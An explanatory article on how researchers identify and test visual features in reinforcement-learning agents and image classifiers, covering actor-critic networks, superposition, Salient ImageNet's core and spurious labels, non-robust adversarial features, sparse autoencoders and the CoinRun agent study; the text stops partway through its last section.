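# What visual features mean in the policies of reinforcement-learning agents

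## What a visual feature is and three senses in which it can matter

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, using rewards. The agent receives an observation of its surroundings, takes an action and gets a numerical reward, which is positive when things go well and zero or negative when they don't. Over many repetitions, training makes the agent more likely to take actions that led to positive rewards. The observations are often images, such as frames of a video game or pictures from a camera beside a robot arm. The agent then has to choose an action from raw pixels, and nobody specifies in advance which parts of the image matter.

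Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute internally, have examined agents of this kind to see which visual patterns they detect. Some parts of the network respond to coins or obstacles, as one would hope. Others respond to scenery, an on-screen timer, or mixtures that nobody can name. These findings alone usually don't show why the agent acts as it does, because "the network responds to clouds" and "clouds affect what the agent does" are different claims that need different evidence.

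### From pixels to an action

In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) trained agents on Procgen, a suite of sixteen video games with computer-generated levels. Each observation is a 64-by-64-pixel image with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers in total, and the agent has fifteen possible actions.

Convolutional layers process the image first. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, say five pixels by five, across the picture and computes a weighted sum of the values under it at every position. Each filter produces one map of these sums, called a channel, with higher numbers where the local patch fits the filter better. A layer has dozens of filters, and the next layer runs its own filters over all the resulting channels together, which lets it respond to arrangements of simpler patterns. In *Understanding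 AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit Zeiler and Fergus with showing in 2014 that an image classifier's early layers respond to edges and its deeper layers to more complicated patterns.

Many agents then end in two outputs, an arrangement with the name actor-critic network. The actor is the policy, the part that turns an observation into a choice. It produces one probability for each available action, and the agent draws its next move from those probabilities. The critic is the value function, a single number that estimates how much reward the agent will still collect from here:

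V(x) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here x is the current situation, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over the ways the episode might go under the current policy, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Ninja, one of the Procgen games, gives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. If γ is 0.99, for example, an agent certain to reach the goal in 24 steps has a value of about 7.9, and one certain to reach it in 50 steps has a value of about 6.1.

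The critic is used only during training. After each action, the training procedure computes r + γV(x′) − V(x), where r is the reward just received and x′ is the new situation. If the result is positive, things went better than the critic had estimated, and the update makes that action more likely. A negative result makes it less likely. In practice, the procedure combines these differences over many steps into one figure, the advantage. Deleting the critic's output after training would not change how the agent acts.

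So a finding about the value function doesn't necessarily apply to the policy. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates this with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line, where accepting a defective part ends the episode. To act perfectly, the actor only needs to distinguish good parts from defective ones, while the critic needs to track how many parts are still to come to predict reward perfectly. An agent that had only the critic's ideal summary of the scene couldn't tell good parts from defective ones, so the best it could do would be to reject everything.

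A similar division appears in real networks. Garcin and colleagues trained agents on Procgen with PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm, first with early layers shared between the actor and the critic, then with a separate network for each. When the networks were separate, the actor's activations carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, while the critic's carried 35% more. Information about the action the agent had just taken rose by 23% in the actor and fell by 48% in the critic.

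The critic can still affect behaviour. When the actor and critic share early layers, anything the critic needs ends up in layers the actor also uses. Even a fully separate critic has an influence, because its estimates guide the policy updates and so affect what the agent later sees. Garcin and colleagues found 37% more information about future reward in the separate actor than in the network with shared layers, although the actor was not trained to predict reward. They think the critic had steered the agent towards situations that contain more of this information. The share of the available information that the actor extracted had barely changed.

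### Channels, directions and mixed features

A feature is a unit, a channel or a direction in a network's activations that responds to some pattern in the input. At any one position in the picture, a layer with 32 channels produces 32 numbers. These are the coordinates of a point in a 32-dimensional activation space, where each channel is an axis. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of channels, such as 0.8 of channel 3 plus 0.6 of channel 17, and the strength of the feature is how far the point lies along that direction.

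That definition does not require a feature to mean anything. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature purely geometrically and treats its meaning as a separate empirical question. People also use "feature" both for something inside the network and for something in the image. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two with the philosophers' terms "vehicle" and "content". Here it is enough to use "feature" for the internal component and "pattern" for whatever in the image activates it.

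A single channel often responds to several patterns with no evident connection between them. The most common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the reading for feature 1 is 1.31 instead of 1, because feature 2 contributes cos 72° ≈ 0.31 of its own strength. That error is tolerable, but it is larger for directions that aren't neighbours. Features 1 and 3 are 144° apart, and if both are active at strength 1, the reading for feature 1 drops to about 0.19. Superposition works only when few features are active at once.

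Each of the two channels, which are the axes of the plane, therefore responds to several of the five patterns. A researcher who looks at one channel sees a mixture of patterns, even if a cleaner description exists along some other direction. Researchers still dispute whether superposition explains most of the mixed channels in real networks.

### What a feature responds to and what it does

Researchers have a handful of standard tools for studying a feature, and they answer different questions.

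Dataset examples are the real observations, or patches of them, that activate a feature most strongly. A person looks through them and tries to say what they have in common. The resulting description covers what the feature responds to, at least when it is most active, but not how the rest of the network uses the feature.

Attribution divides a network's output among its inputs or internal activations. If the value estimate is 8 against a baseline of 5, an attribution might assign +4 to a coin feature and −1 to an obstacle feature. These shares relate features to the output, which dataset examples do not, but they depend on the choice of baseline and method. An attribution for the value function also doesn't directly show how features affect the policy.

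A saliency map is an overlay on the observation that marks the regions that most affect an output. It doesn't show which pattern in a region is responsible for the effect, or which internal feature represents that pattern.

Ablating a feature means removing it from the network's computation, typically by setting it to zero, and rerunning the network to see what changes. This is the most direct test of how a feature affects an output. But if the feature responds to two unrelated patterns, ablation removes its response to both, and either could account for the change.

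Joshi and colleagues, writing about language models, sort this kind of evidence by the claims it supports. An accurate description of when a feature activates is an association and leaves the feature's causal role open, because something else in the network may drive both the feature and the output. Ablation is an intervention and supports a causal claim, but only for the removal method used and the inputs tested. The same reasoning applies to agents, where the tested inputs are usually levels of one game.

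### Three ways to matter to the task

People say that a pattern "matters to the task" and mean at least three things by it.

They may mean that the right action depends on the pattern, so that changing the pattern while holding everything else in the situation fixed would change the best move. A pit in front of the agent clearly matters in this sense. This dependence is a fact about the game, and one can work it out without looking at any network.

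A visual feature may matter in the sense that it predicts reward in the training data. Whether it does depends on which levels the agent played and how it played them, so the relationship can change completely when the levels change.

Or they may mean that the network uses the pattern, so that some output would change if the network stopped registering it. This is a fact about one trained network, and anyone stating it has to say which output would change. It isn't enough for the network to carry information about the pattern. Williams and colleagues report a similar dispute about language models, in which the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann argued that an internal state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce appropriate behaviour.

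Suppose an agent trains on a hundred levels of a game like CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level. In exactly one of those levels, a cloud hangs in the background about ten steps before the coin.

The right action does not depend on the cloud, because painting it out of the image while leaving the platforms and hazards in place would not change the best jump.

In the training data, the cloud predicts reward very well. Whenever it is in view, the coin is ten steps away, so with a reward of 10 and a γ of 0.99 the true value is about 9.0, compared with 3.7 at a hundred steps away. A critic that detects the cloud can therefore estimate value better than one that doesn't. On new levels, a cloud may appear anywhere, so it no longer predicts reward. Such a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later is called a distribution shift.

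It isn't yet clear whether the network uses the cloud. This can be tested by erasing the cloud from the frame, or ablating the feature that responds to it, and checking whether the value estimate and action probabilities change. If the value estimate falls but the action probabilities stay the same, the network uses the cloud to predict value but not to choose an action in that frame. If the probabilities change too, the agent may have memorised a rule like "jump when the cloud appears", which works on that level but could be fatal on another. If neither changes, the cloud has no detectable effect in that frame, though the network might be getting the same information from a wall that always stands beneath it.

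The cloud example is invented, but Raileanu and Fergus describe a similar real case. They compare two levels of Ninja whose opening scenes differ in nothing that matters for play, and in both the right move is to go right. A standard agent takes 24 steps to finish the level with a black background and 50 to finish the one with a blue background. An agent trained on 200 levels correctly assigned the black opening a higher value, although the background itself "has no causal effect" on the value. They interpret this as the agent using the background to recognise the level and so tell how long it was. In support, they show that the agent's value estimate rose almost linearly over the course of a level, as if it tracked the number of steps remaining. The value estimate of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this linear trend.

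That is decent evidence that the value function uses something specific to the level, but it doesn't identify the feature or show whether the policy suffers. To investigate the policy, Raileanu and Fergus gave it a separate network. Their agent scored 162 on unseen levels, on a scale where the standard agent scores 100. They also trained the policy network to predict advantages, so the gain can't all be credited to the separation. But on the four games where they tried having the policy network predict values instead, the agent did worse on unseen levels, as one would expect if predicting values makes the policy depend on scenery.

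### Four labels for features

The common labels for features describe different properties, so two of them can apply to the same feature. A task-relevant feature responds to something that the right action depends on. A background feature responds to scenery or display elements that don't affect which action is right. A spurious feature responds to a pattern that accompanies success in the training data but isn't part of what defines success. A feature is uninterpretable if people find no consistent description of what it responds to.

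| What the feature responds to | Does the right action depend on it? | Does it predict reward in training? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pit just ahead of the agent | Yes | Usually | Task-relevant |
| The cloud near the end of one level | No | Yes | Background and spurious |
| A brick texture equally common everywhere | No | No | Background |
| A mixture nobody can describe | Can't say | Measurable | Uninterpretable |

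The table has no column for whether the network uses the feature, because none of the labels shows this. An agent can have a feature that reliably detects pits but hardly affects its jumps.

A feature that responds to the background can still be easy to describe. "Responds to a white cloud in the upper right of the screen" is a clear description, and a researcher could check it against a thousand frames and find it right every time. But a clear, accurate description is not evidence that the feature has anything to do with playing well, and a set of well-named features may consist largely of features that respond to scenery.

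If a feature is uninterpretable, we can't test whether the right action depends on the pattern it detects, because we don't know which pattern to change. We can still measure whether the feature's activation correlates with reward, and we can ablate the feature to see whether the agent acts differently. Ablation may change the agent's behavior a great deal even though we can't say what the feature represents.

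## Object and background features in image classifiers

Sorting features into relevant and irrelevant is easier in an image classifier than in an agent, because every picture has a label. In a picture labeled "otter", the fur is part of the labeled object, while the river is background. The largest attempt at this kind of sorting is Salient ImageNet, which is built on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes and about 1,300 training images per class.

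Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a visual attribute core for a class if it is always part of the object's definition. They call it spurious if it is likely to appear with the object but isn't part of it, such as fingers for the class "band aid". They first told the people sorting the attributes that an attribute was spurious if it could be removed without changing the label. Those people marked limbs as spurious for "dog", since a dog is still recognisable with its limbs hidden. Under the final definition, limbs are core. A core attribute is therefore part of the object, but people and networks don't necessarily need it to recognise the object.

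### From a class to five labelled features

The procedure starts from a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier with 2,048 units in the layer just before its output. Singla and Feizi used an adversarially trained version. In adversarial training, an algorithm alters each training image slightly, in the way that most increases the classifier's error, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. The resulting network is less accurate on ordinary photographs, but people find its units much easier to interpret.

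Nobody can inspect 2,048 units for each of 1,000 classes, so the next step is to choose a few. The network's score for a class is a weighted sum of the 2,048 activations, which means that each unit's contribution is its activation times its weight. For class i and unit j, Singla and Feizi took the unit's average activation over the training images that the network assigns to that class, r̄ⱼ(i), and multiplied it by the weight:

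importance(i, j) = r̄ⱼ(i) · wᵢⱼ

For example, if a unit averages 2.0 on those images and its weight is 0.3, it adds an average of 0.6 to the class score. The method selects the five units with the highest importance. An earlier method looked for features that correlate with the network's mistakes, but it would miss a network that classifies every duck correctly by relying on the water.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw two panels. One described the class with its names, a definition, Wikipedia links and three photographs. The other showed the five images that activated the unit most, with a heatmap and an amplified version of each. The heatmap is the unit's channel stretched to the size of the photograph, so it shows where in the picture the unit responds. To make the amplified version, a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's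 activation, which exaggerates whatever the unit detects. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the amplified image showed that the unit responded to the wires.

Five workers judged each feature, choosing between "main object", "separate object" and "background". If at least three chose either of the last two, the feature counted as spurious for that class, whether the vote was narrow or unanimous. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) shows the votes on one feature for the class Alpine ibex. Two workers chose the main object, two the background and one a separate object, so the feature counted as spurious. One worker thought the focus was on the animal's head and leg, while others thought it was on the mountain.

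The first round covered 232 classes, and *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended it to all 1,000, giving 5,000 pairs of a class and a feature. Of these, 4,370 were labelled core and 630 spurious. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15. Three such classes, "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", had already appeared in the first round. Presumably the network recognises a space bar largely by the rest of the keyboard.

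The labels "core" and "spurious" each apply to a feature paired with a class, so the same feature can get both. For example, a feature that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of the spurious features were also core for some other class, so it would be a mistake to treat this network's spurious features as useless detectors.

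### What the validation checked

Each label was based on only five images. A feature might respond to water in those five and to something else in the next two hundred, so the researchers ran a second study. For each pair of class and feature, they ranked the training images in the class by how strongly they activated the feature and took the top 260, about a fifth of the class. From these they picked the five with the weakest activation and ten others at random, and asked workers whether the heatmaps highlighted the same attribute throughout.

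They did for 4,763 of the 5,000 pairs. The rate was 96.48% for core features and 86.83% for spurious ones, so 83 of the 630 spurious features failed. (The two published accounts disagree about the pass mark: Singla and colleagues describe a majority of the five workers, and Wang and colleagues describe at least four.)

Workers in the second study checked whether a feature responds to the same thing from one image to another. They didn't vote again on whether the attribute was part of the object, so these percentages don't measure the accuracy of the labels, and a feature could pass with the wrong label. The workers also didn't check the other four-fifths of each class.

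### Whether classifiers use the spurious regions

The importance score shows that a unit contributes to a class score in one adversarially trained network. To find out whether other classifiers depend on the same patterns, Singla and Feizi worked on the photographs themselves. They used the heatmaps as masks and added random noise to the masked region:

x* = x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here x is the image, z is the noise, m is a mask with values from 0 to 1, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The noise level σ was usually 0.25, low enough that a person can still see what is in the picture. If adding noise to a region lowers accuracy, the classifier was using something in that region. They preferred noise to blacking the region out because classifiers haven't trained on photographs with blacked-out regions, and accuracy might fall just because the picture looks strange.

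An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of images in the class "drake". Adding noise to any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any one of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Drakes are an extreme case, but across four ordinary classifiers the average drop in accuracy was about the same whether the noise was on core or spurious regions.

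Singla and colleagues then tested 42 classifiers with a revised measure. Core accuracy, A_c, is accuracy with noise on everything outside the core regions, and spurious accuracy, A_s, is accuracy with noise on the core regions. A classifier that tolerates noise well will score high on both, so they divided the gap by the largest gap possible at that overall level:

relative core sensitivity = (A_c − A_s) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

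where ā is the average of the two accuracies. With a core accuracy of 70% and a spurious accuracy of 50%, ā is 60% and the result is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41. Transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other, averaged 0.23, so they seem to rely more on the surroundings. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to any of this. Two of the classifiers differed by 0.37 points on clean images and by 9.23 points in core accuracy.

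Wang and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the 42-classifier study, later criticised the noise test because noisy patches are also unnatural, the results vary with the amount of noise, and only some classifiers have been trained on noisy images. They instead used unaltered photographs, sorting each class's images by how strongly the class's spurious features responded to them, then comparing accuracy on the ten highest and ten lowest validation images. All 89 classifiers they tested were 10 to 30 points less accurate when the spurious cue was weak or missing. The classifiers also tended to have large gaps on the same classes (an average correlation of 0.69), which suggests that reliance on spurious cues comes mostly from the training data.

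In 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was instead lower when the spurious cue was strong. For "car wheel" it was 54.2% lower, because the cue was the body of a car, and ImageNet has several classes for cars. The classifiers used the cue in these images, but it led them to a different label.

The two tests gave very different results for CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Without further training on ImageNet, CLIP's transformers had the lowest relative core sensitivity of any model in the noise test. In the sorted photographs, CLIP did much better on images without the cue than the trend across other classifiers predicted. Perhaps CLIP is unusually sensitive to patchy noise and not especially dependent on scenery, but neither study settles this. The sorted photographs may also differ in more than the cue. An otter on land may be in an odd pose or further from the camera,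 so the missing water may not account for the whole gap.

### Features that predict well but have no name

An adversarially trained network is convenient because people can interpret its units, but it may not use some patterns that ordinary classifiers do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the missed patterns are mainly ones with no meaning to a person, which arguably should be left out of a study of spurious cues. That is reasonable for their purpose, but such patterns can be very good predictors.

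The evidence comes from adversarial examples, images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The common view was that they exploit flaws in the classifier. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them exploit real regularities in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The label y is +1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it goes along with the label on average:

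E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if this still holds after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Suppose a feature's value is +1 or −1 and matches the label on 80% of images. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the permitted changes can shift the value by at most 0.1, its usefulness stays at or above 0.5 and the feature is robust. If they can flip the value on every image, its usefulness can fall to −1, and the feature is useful but non-robust.

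To show that ordinary classifiers learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and altered each one imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a chosen wrong class, which they then used as its label. A new classifier trained only on these images got 63.3% of normal, correctly labelled test images right when the wrong classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when all images from a given class got the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the real data gave 95.3%.

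The 43.7% figure is the stronger evidence. With random targets, a little visible information about the new label can leak into the altered images, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept in *Discussion and Author Responses*. With fixed targets, everything a person can see points to the wrong answer, so a classifier that learned only visible patterns would fail on unaltered images. This one must have learned something in the alterations that also predicts the class of unaltered images.

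*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) is the main published reply. Nakkiran altered images in ways that fool one classifier but not ten others trained on the same task. The alterations fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a new classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard method. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with these images, the new classifier got only 2.5% of normal images right because it had learned the wrong labels from the images' visible content. So some adversarial examples exploit flaws in one particular network and contain nothing worth learning.

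Nakkiran also calls the formal definition vacuous because it implies that every dataset has non-robust features. For any robust feature, one can define another function that matches it on all the real images but gives different values on inputs very close to them. The objection seems right about the formula. Ilyas and colleagues had already noted that the definition includes some features they didn't intend, and they rely more on the experiment.

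Engstrom and colleagues respond that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. Nakkiran agrees that the standard method finds such features, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still separates samples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that don't.

Useful non-robust features are hard to label because they are neither core nor spurious in Singla and Feizi's sense. Workers who can't see a pattern can't judge whether it belongs to the otter, and they can't dismiss it as noise either, since it may predict the class well on new photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a network that relies on such features can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

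### Sparse autoencoders

Salient ImageNet treated single units as its features, and it needed a specially trained network to make them readable. A sparse autoencoder is a way to look for better features in a network that has already finished training. It is a second, small network that takes the first network's activations a, say 2,048 numbers, and rewrites them using a much larger dictionary of perhaps 16,000 features, of which only a few dozen are active for any one image:

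z = ReLU(W·a + b)

â = D·z + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one dictionary feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction in activation space. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following quantity small:

‖a − â‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. Unless the length of D's columns is constrained, training could lower the second term by shrinking z and enlarging D rather than by using fewer features. If a network represents five features with two units, as in the pentagon of overlapping directions described earlier, a dictionary with five entries could in principle recover all five.

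Researchers have applied the method to large vision transformers, including CLIP's image encoder, since at least 2024. It gives them a longer list of candidate features, many of which are easier to describe than single units. They can also ablate a dictionary feature by setting its entry in z to zero and converting the result back into activations.

The dictionary depends on choices such as its size and λ. The reconstruction is never exact, so whatever the autoencoder leaves out goes unexamined. Someone still has to look at the top images for each entry and decide whether it represents object or background, and an entry may well be one of the predictive patterns that nobody can name.

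### What changes for an agent

Salient ImageNet could ask people a clear question because each image had a class. A frame from a platform game has no such label. It may show a coin, a saw, some ground and a patch of sky, with no indication of which is the "main object". The natural replacement is to ask whether the right action depends on the pattern, but the answer can change within a second. A saw just ahead matters a great deal but may not matter at all once the agent has passed it. The person answering also has to know how to play.

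It is also less obvious which output to use in an agent. Singla and Feizi picked the five features that contributed most to a class score, but an agent's top five features for "jump" may differ from its top five for the value estimate.

A classifier's answer also has no effect on the next photograph, whereas an agent's actions affect what it sees next. An agent that jumps a moment late sees different frames from then on, and an error that barely changes the action probabilities in one frame can end the episode two seconds later. Adding noise to the clouds in stored frames would therefore measure only the immediate effect. Measuring the later effects would require letting the agent keep playing with the clouds altered.

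The stored frames also depend on how the agent plays. If it always stays on the upper platforms, hardly any frames will show the lower ones up close, and a feature that responds to hazards there may look inactive or meaningless. After more training, the agent may take another route, and the same feature could then have completely different top images.

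## How object features were found and tested in a CoinRun agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun. They named several of its internal features and worked out how much each contributed to the value estimate. Then they removed two features, one at a time, and let the agent play thousands of new levels to see what killed it.

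### The game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they have never played (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The agent starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Along the way, the agent encounters chasms with lava at the bottom, stationary buzzsaws, enemies that walk left and right, and boxes that it can pass or stand on. Hitting a hazard kills the agent at once. The only reward is a fixed amount for the coin, and a level ends when the agent collects it, dies or reaches 1,000 steps.

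A program generates each level from a number called a seed. It first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the level's length, height and number of obstacles. There are 2³² seeds, so an agent can keep getting new levels throughout training.

The observation is a 64-by-64-pixel colour image with the agent always in the centre. Since a single image can't show how fast the agent is moving, the game paints two small squares in the top left corner. The left square runs from black (full speed to the left) to white (full speed to the right), and the other does the same for falling and rising. The correct action depends on these squares, so a feature that responds to them is task-relevant, even though they look like decoration.

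Hilton and colleagues trained their agent with PPO for about two billion steps on freshly generated levels. The agent has nine actions, three of which do nothing, and no memory, so it chooses each action from the current image alone. Because the coin is the only reward and the discount factor is 0.999, the value estimate can be read as the probability of getting the coin, reduced slightly for every step the agent still needs to reach it. They report that the trained agent fails about one level in 200, but their test on 10,000 levels gives a failure rate of 0.73%, or about one in 140.

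### Why the third layer

The network has five convolutional layers. The first has 16 channels and seven-by-seven filters, and the others have 32 channels and five-by-five filters. After every convolutional layer except the second, a pooling step merges each two-by-two block of positions into one. Two fully connected layers follow, in which every unit receives every number from the layer before. A last layer then produces the value estimate and nine numbers that become the action probabilities. The actor and the critic therefore share every layer except the last.

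Hilton and colleagues found features much easier to name in the third convolutional layer than in any other. Many features in that layer responded to one kind of object. Features in earlier layers seemed to be mostly memorised colour patterns for telling the game's few images apart, while those in later layers seemed to combine objects in ways that nobody could decipher.

They suspect this has to do with CoinRun changing only the arrangement of objects from level to level, while its small stock of pictures and its few rules stay fixed. An agent can memorise the pictures and rules, but it needs general detectors for objects that may appear anywhere. When they trained an agent on only 100 levels, they could name far fewer of its features, which fits this explanation.

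The size of the image patch that affects each activation may also matter. In the first layer, the patch is 7 by 7 pixels, too small to include much of an object and its surroundings. In the third layer it is 24 by 24 pixels, and by the fifth it is wider than the whole image.

Hilton and colleagues also simplified the network, cutting a published design from 12 convolutional layers to five. In the deeper network, the object features were spread over several layers and mixed with less readable ones. The researchers therefore studied an agent built to be easy to study, although they say the changes did not noticeably reduce its performance.

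### Dividing the value estimate among activations

The next step was to find out how much each activation in the third layer contributes to the value estimate, V(x). If a denotes all the activations in that layer and F denotes the rest of the network, then V(x) = F(a).

The obvious method of multiplying each activation by its gradient can miss what an activation contributes to the output. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced the method that Hilton and colleagues used, gives the example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 and x is responsible for all of it, but the gradient is 0, so the product is 0 too. An agent's value estimate could level off in the same way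 once a coin is clearly in view, and the coin would then appear to contribute nothing.

Their method, integrated gradients, avoids this by turning the activations up gradually from a baseline and adding up the gradient along the way. Hilton and colleagues used a baseline in which every activation in the layer is zero. The attribution to activation i is then

attribution(i) = aᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

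where α goes from 0 (all activations off) to 1 (their actual values). In the simple example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by x = 2 gives an attribution of 1, as it should.

The attributions add up to a known total. Let g(α) = F(αa), the output when every activation is at a fraction α of its actual value. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over all activations of aᵢ · ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa). Integrating that sum from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions, and integrating the slope of g gives g(1) − g(0). So

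sum of attributions = F(a) − F(0) = V(x) − F(0)

In practice, Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral by averaging the gradient at ten points, so the attributions add up only approximately.

The meaning of an attribution depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, such as a black image for a classifier, because the attributions can then be read as shares of the whole output. In the CoinRun agent, F(0), the value estimate when nothing in the third layer is active, is of the same order as the average estimate. A positive attribution therefore means that something raises the estimate relative to that level, and a negative one means that something lowers it. Hilton and colleagues call these "good news" and "bad news". Probably no real frame produces this baseline, however.

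Attributions can also add up to the correct total but divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, which rises by 1 as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight path between those points. The Shapley–Shubik method, borrowed from economics, gives half to each input. They acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four sets of conditions that each single the method out (*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, 2023).

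### From thousands of numbers to a few features

Integrated gradients gives a number for each channel at each position, which means thousands of numbers per frame. Hilton and colleagues reduced these to a handful of features with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of numbers as combinations of a few patterns:

M ≈ W · H, with no negative entries in W or H

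Each row of M is one position in one frame, and each column is one of the 32 channels. Each row of H is a direction in activation space, and W gives the amount of each direction in each row of M. Suppose M had only three channels and three positions, with rows (2, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 0). Two directions, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0), would be enough to describe it exactly. The first row is the first direction, the second row is twice the first direction, and the third row is the second direction.

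The method only works on tables without negative numbers, and attributions can be negative. Hilton and colleagues therefore put the positive and negative parts in separate rows, with the minus signs removed. They took a few thousand frames, spaced far apart, from the agent's play.

They also tried factorising the activations instead of the attributions. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which had combined the same techniques for image classifiers, explains that factorising activations gives the directions that best describe what the network detected, while factorising attributions gives those that best describe what produced the output. For example, a channel that responds to every platform edge is active in nearly every frame, so a good summary of the activations has to include it. If the value estimate hardly depends on that channel, its attributions are close to zero and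 a summary of the attributions can leave it out.

Hilton and colleagues factorised the activations into 16 directions, nine of which were for walls, steps, boxes or the ends of platforms. When they instead factorised the value attributions into four directions, they got one each for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right.

These features matter most for the value estimate, because the researchers computed attributions for that output. Attributions for "jump" might have given a different set of four. The directions were also close to single channels, so the factorisation mostly picked out the most relevant of the 32 channels. It could hardly have done more if the network stores more features than it has channels. Sparse autoencoders are meant for that case. Matrix factorisation is still in use, and *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features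 via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies a variant of it to the activations of language models.

### Optimised images and real ones

To label a direction, researchers need to find out what it responds to. A common approach for image classifiers is to adjust pixels to strengthen the response, as in the amplified Salient ImageNet images, but starting from random noise. This often produces a recognisable texture or part of an object when the classifier was trained on ImageNet, but with the CoinRun agent it produced featureless clouds of colour for every layer after the first.

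Hilton and colleagues tried many ways to fix this, but none noticeably improved the pictures. They made the random shifts of the image between adjustments larger or smaller than usual, and penalised the extreme colours that kept filling the middle of the pictures. They optimised for other targets, including the factorised directions. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated pictures for the objects, added noise to the images, and briefly tried adversarial training, which had made the units of the Salient ImageNet classifier readable.

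Hilton and colleagues think the cause is that CoinRun requires very little visual skill. An agent can recognise a buzzsaw by a small arrangement of pixels that occurs nowhere else in the game. This shortcut works on CoinRun frames, but the optimisation searches all possible images, almost none of which look like CoinRun. The shortcut can also respond strongly to a blur of colour that the game would never show. They ask, without answering, whether such features are related to the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described in classifiers.

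Earlier results from Atari games were mixed. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), Such, Madhavan and colleagues optimised images for agents that played Seaquest, an underwater shooting game. One algorithm's agent produced an image showing submarine positions and a seabed, while another's produced nothing readable. Real frames worked better. By watching a network's activations as the agent played, they noticed a unit that seemed to detect submarines, and the image patches that activated it most did contain submarines.

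Hilton and colleagues also used dataset examples. For each direction, they found the frames and positions with the strongest activation, took only a few examples from any one position to keep the set varied, and cut out the surrounding patches. They then wrote the labels by hand from these patches.

### Labels that fit badly

Some of the labels are clear, such as "coin" and "step". The researchers were unsure about others, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and "left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?", where the question mark is part of the label.

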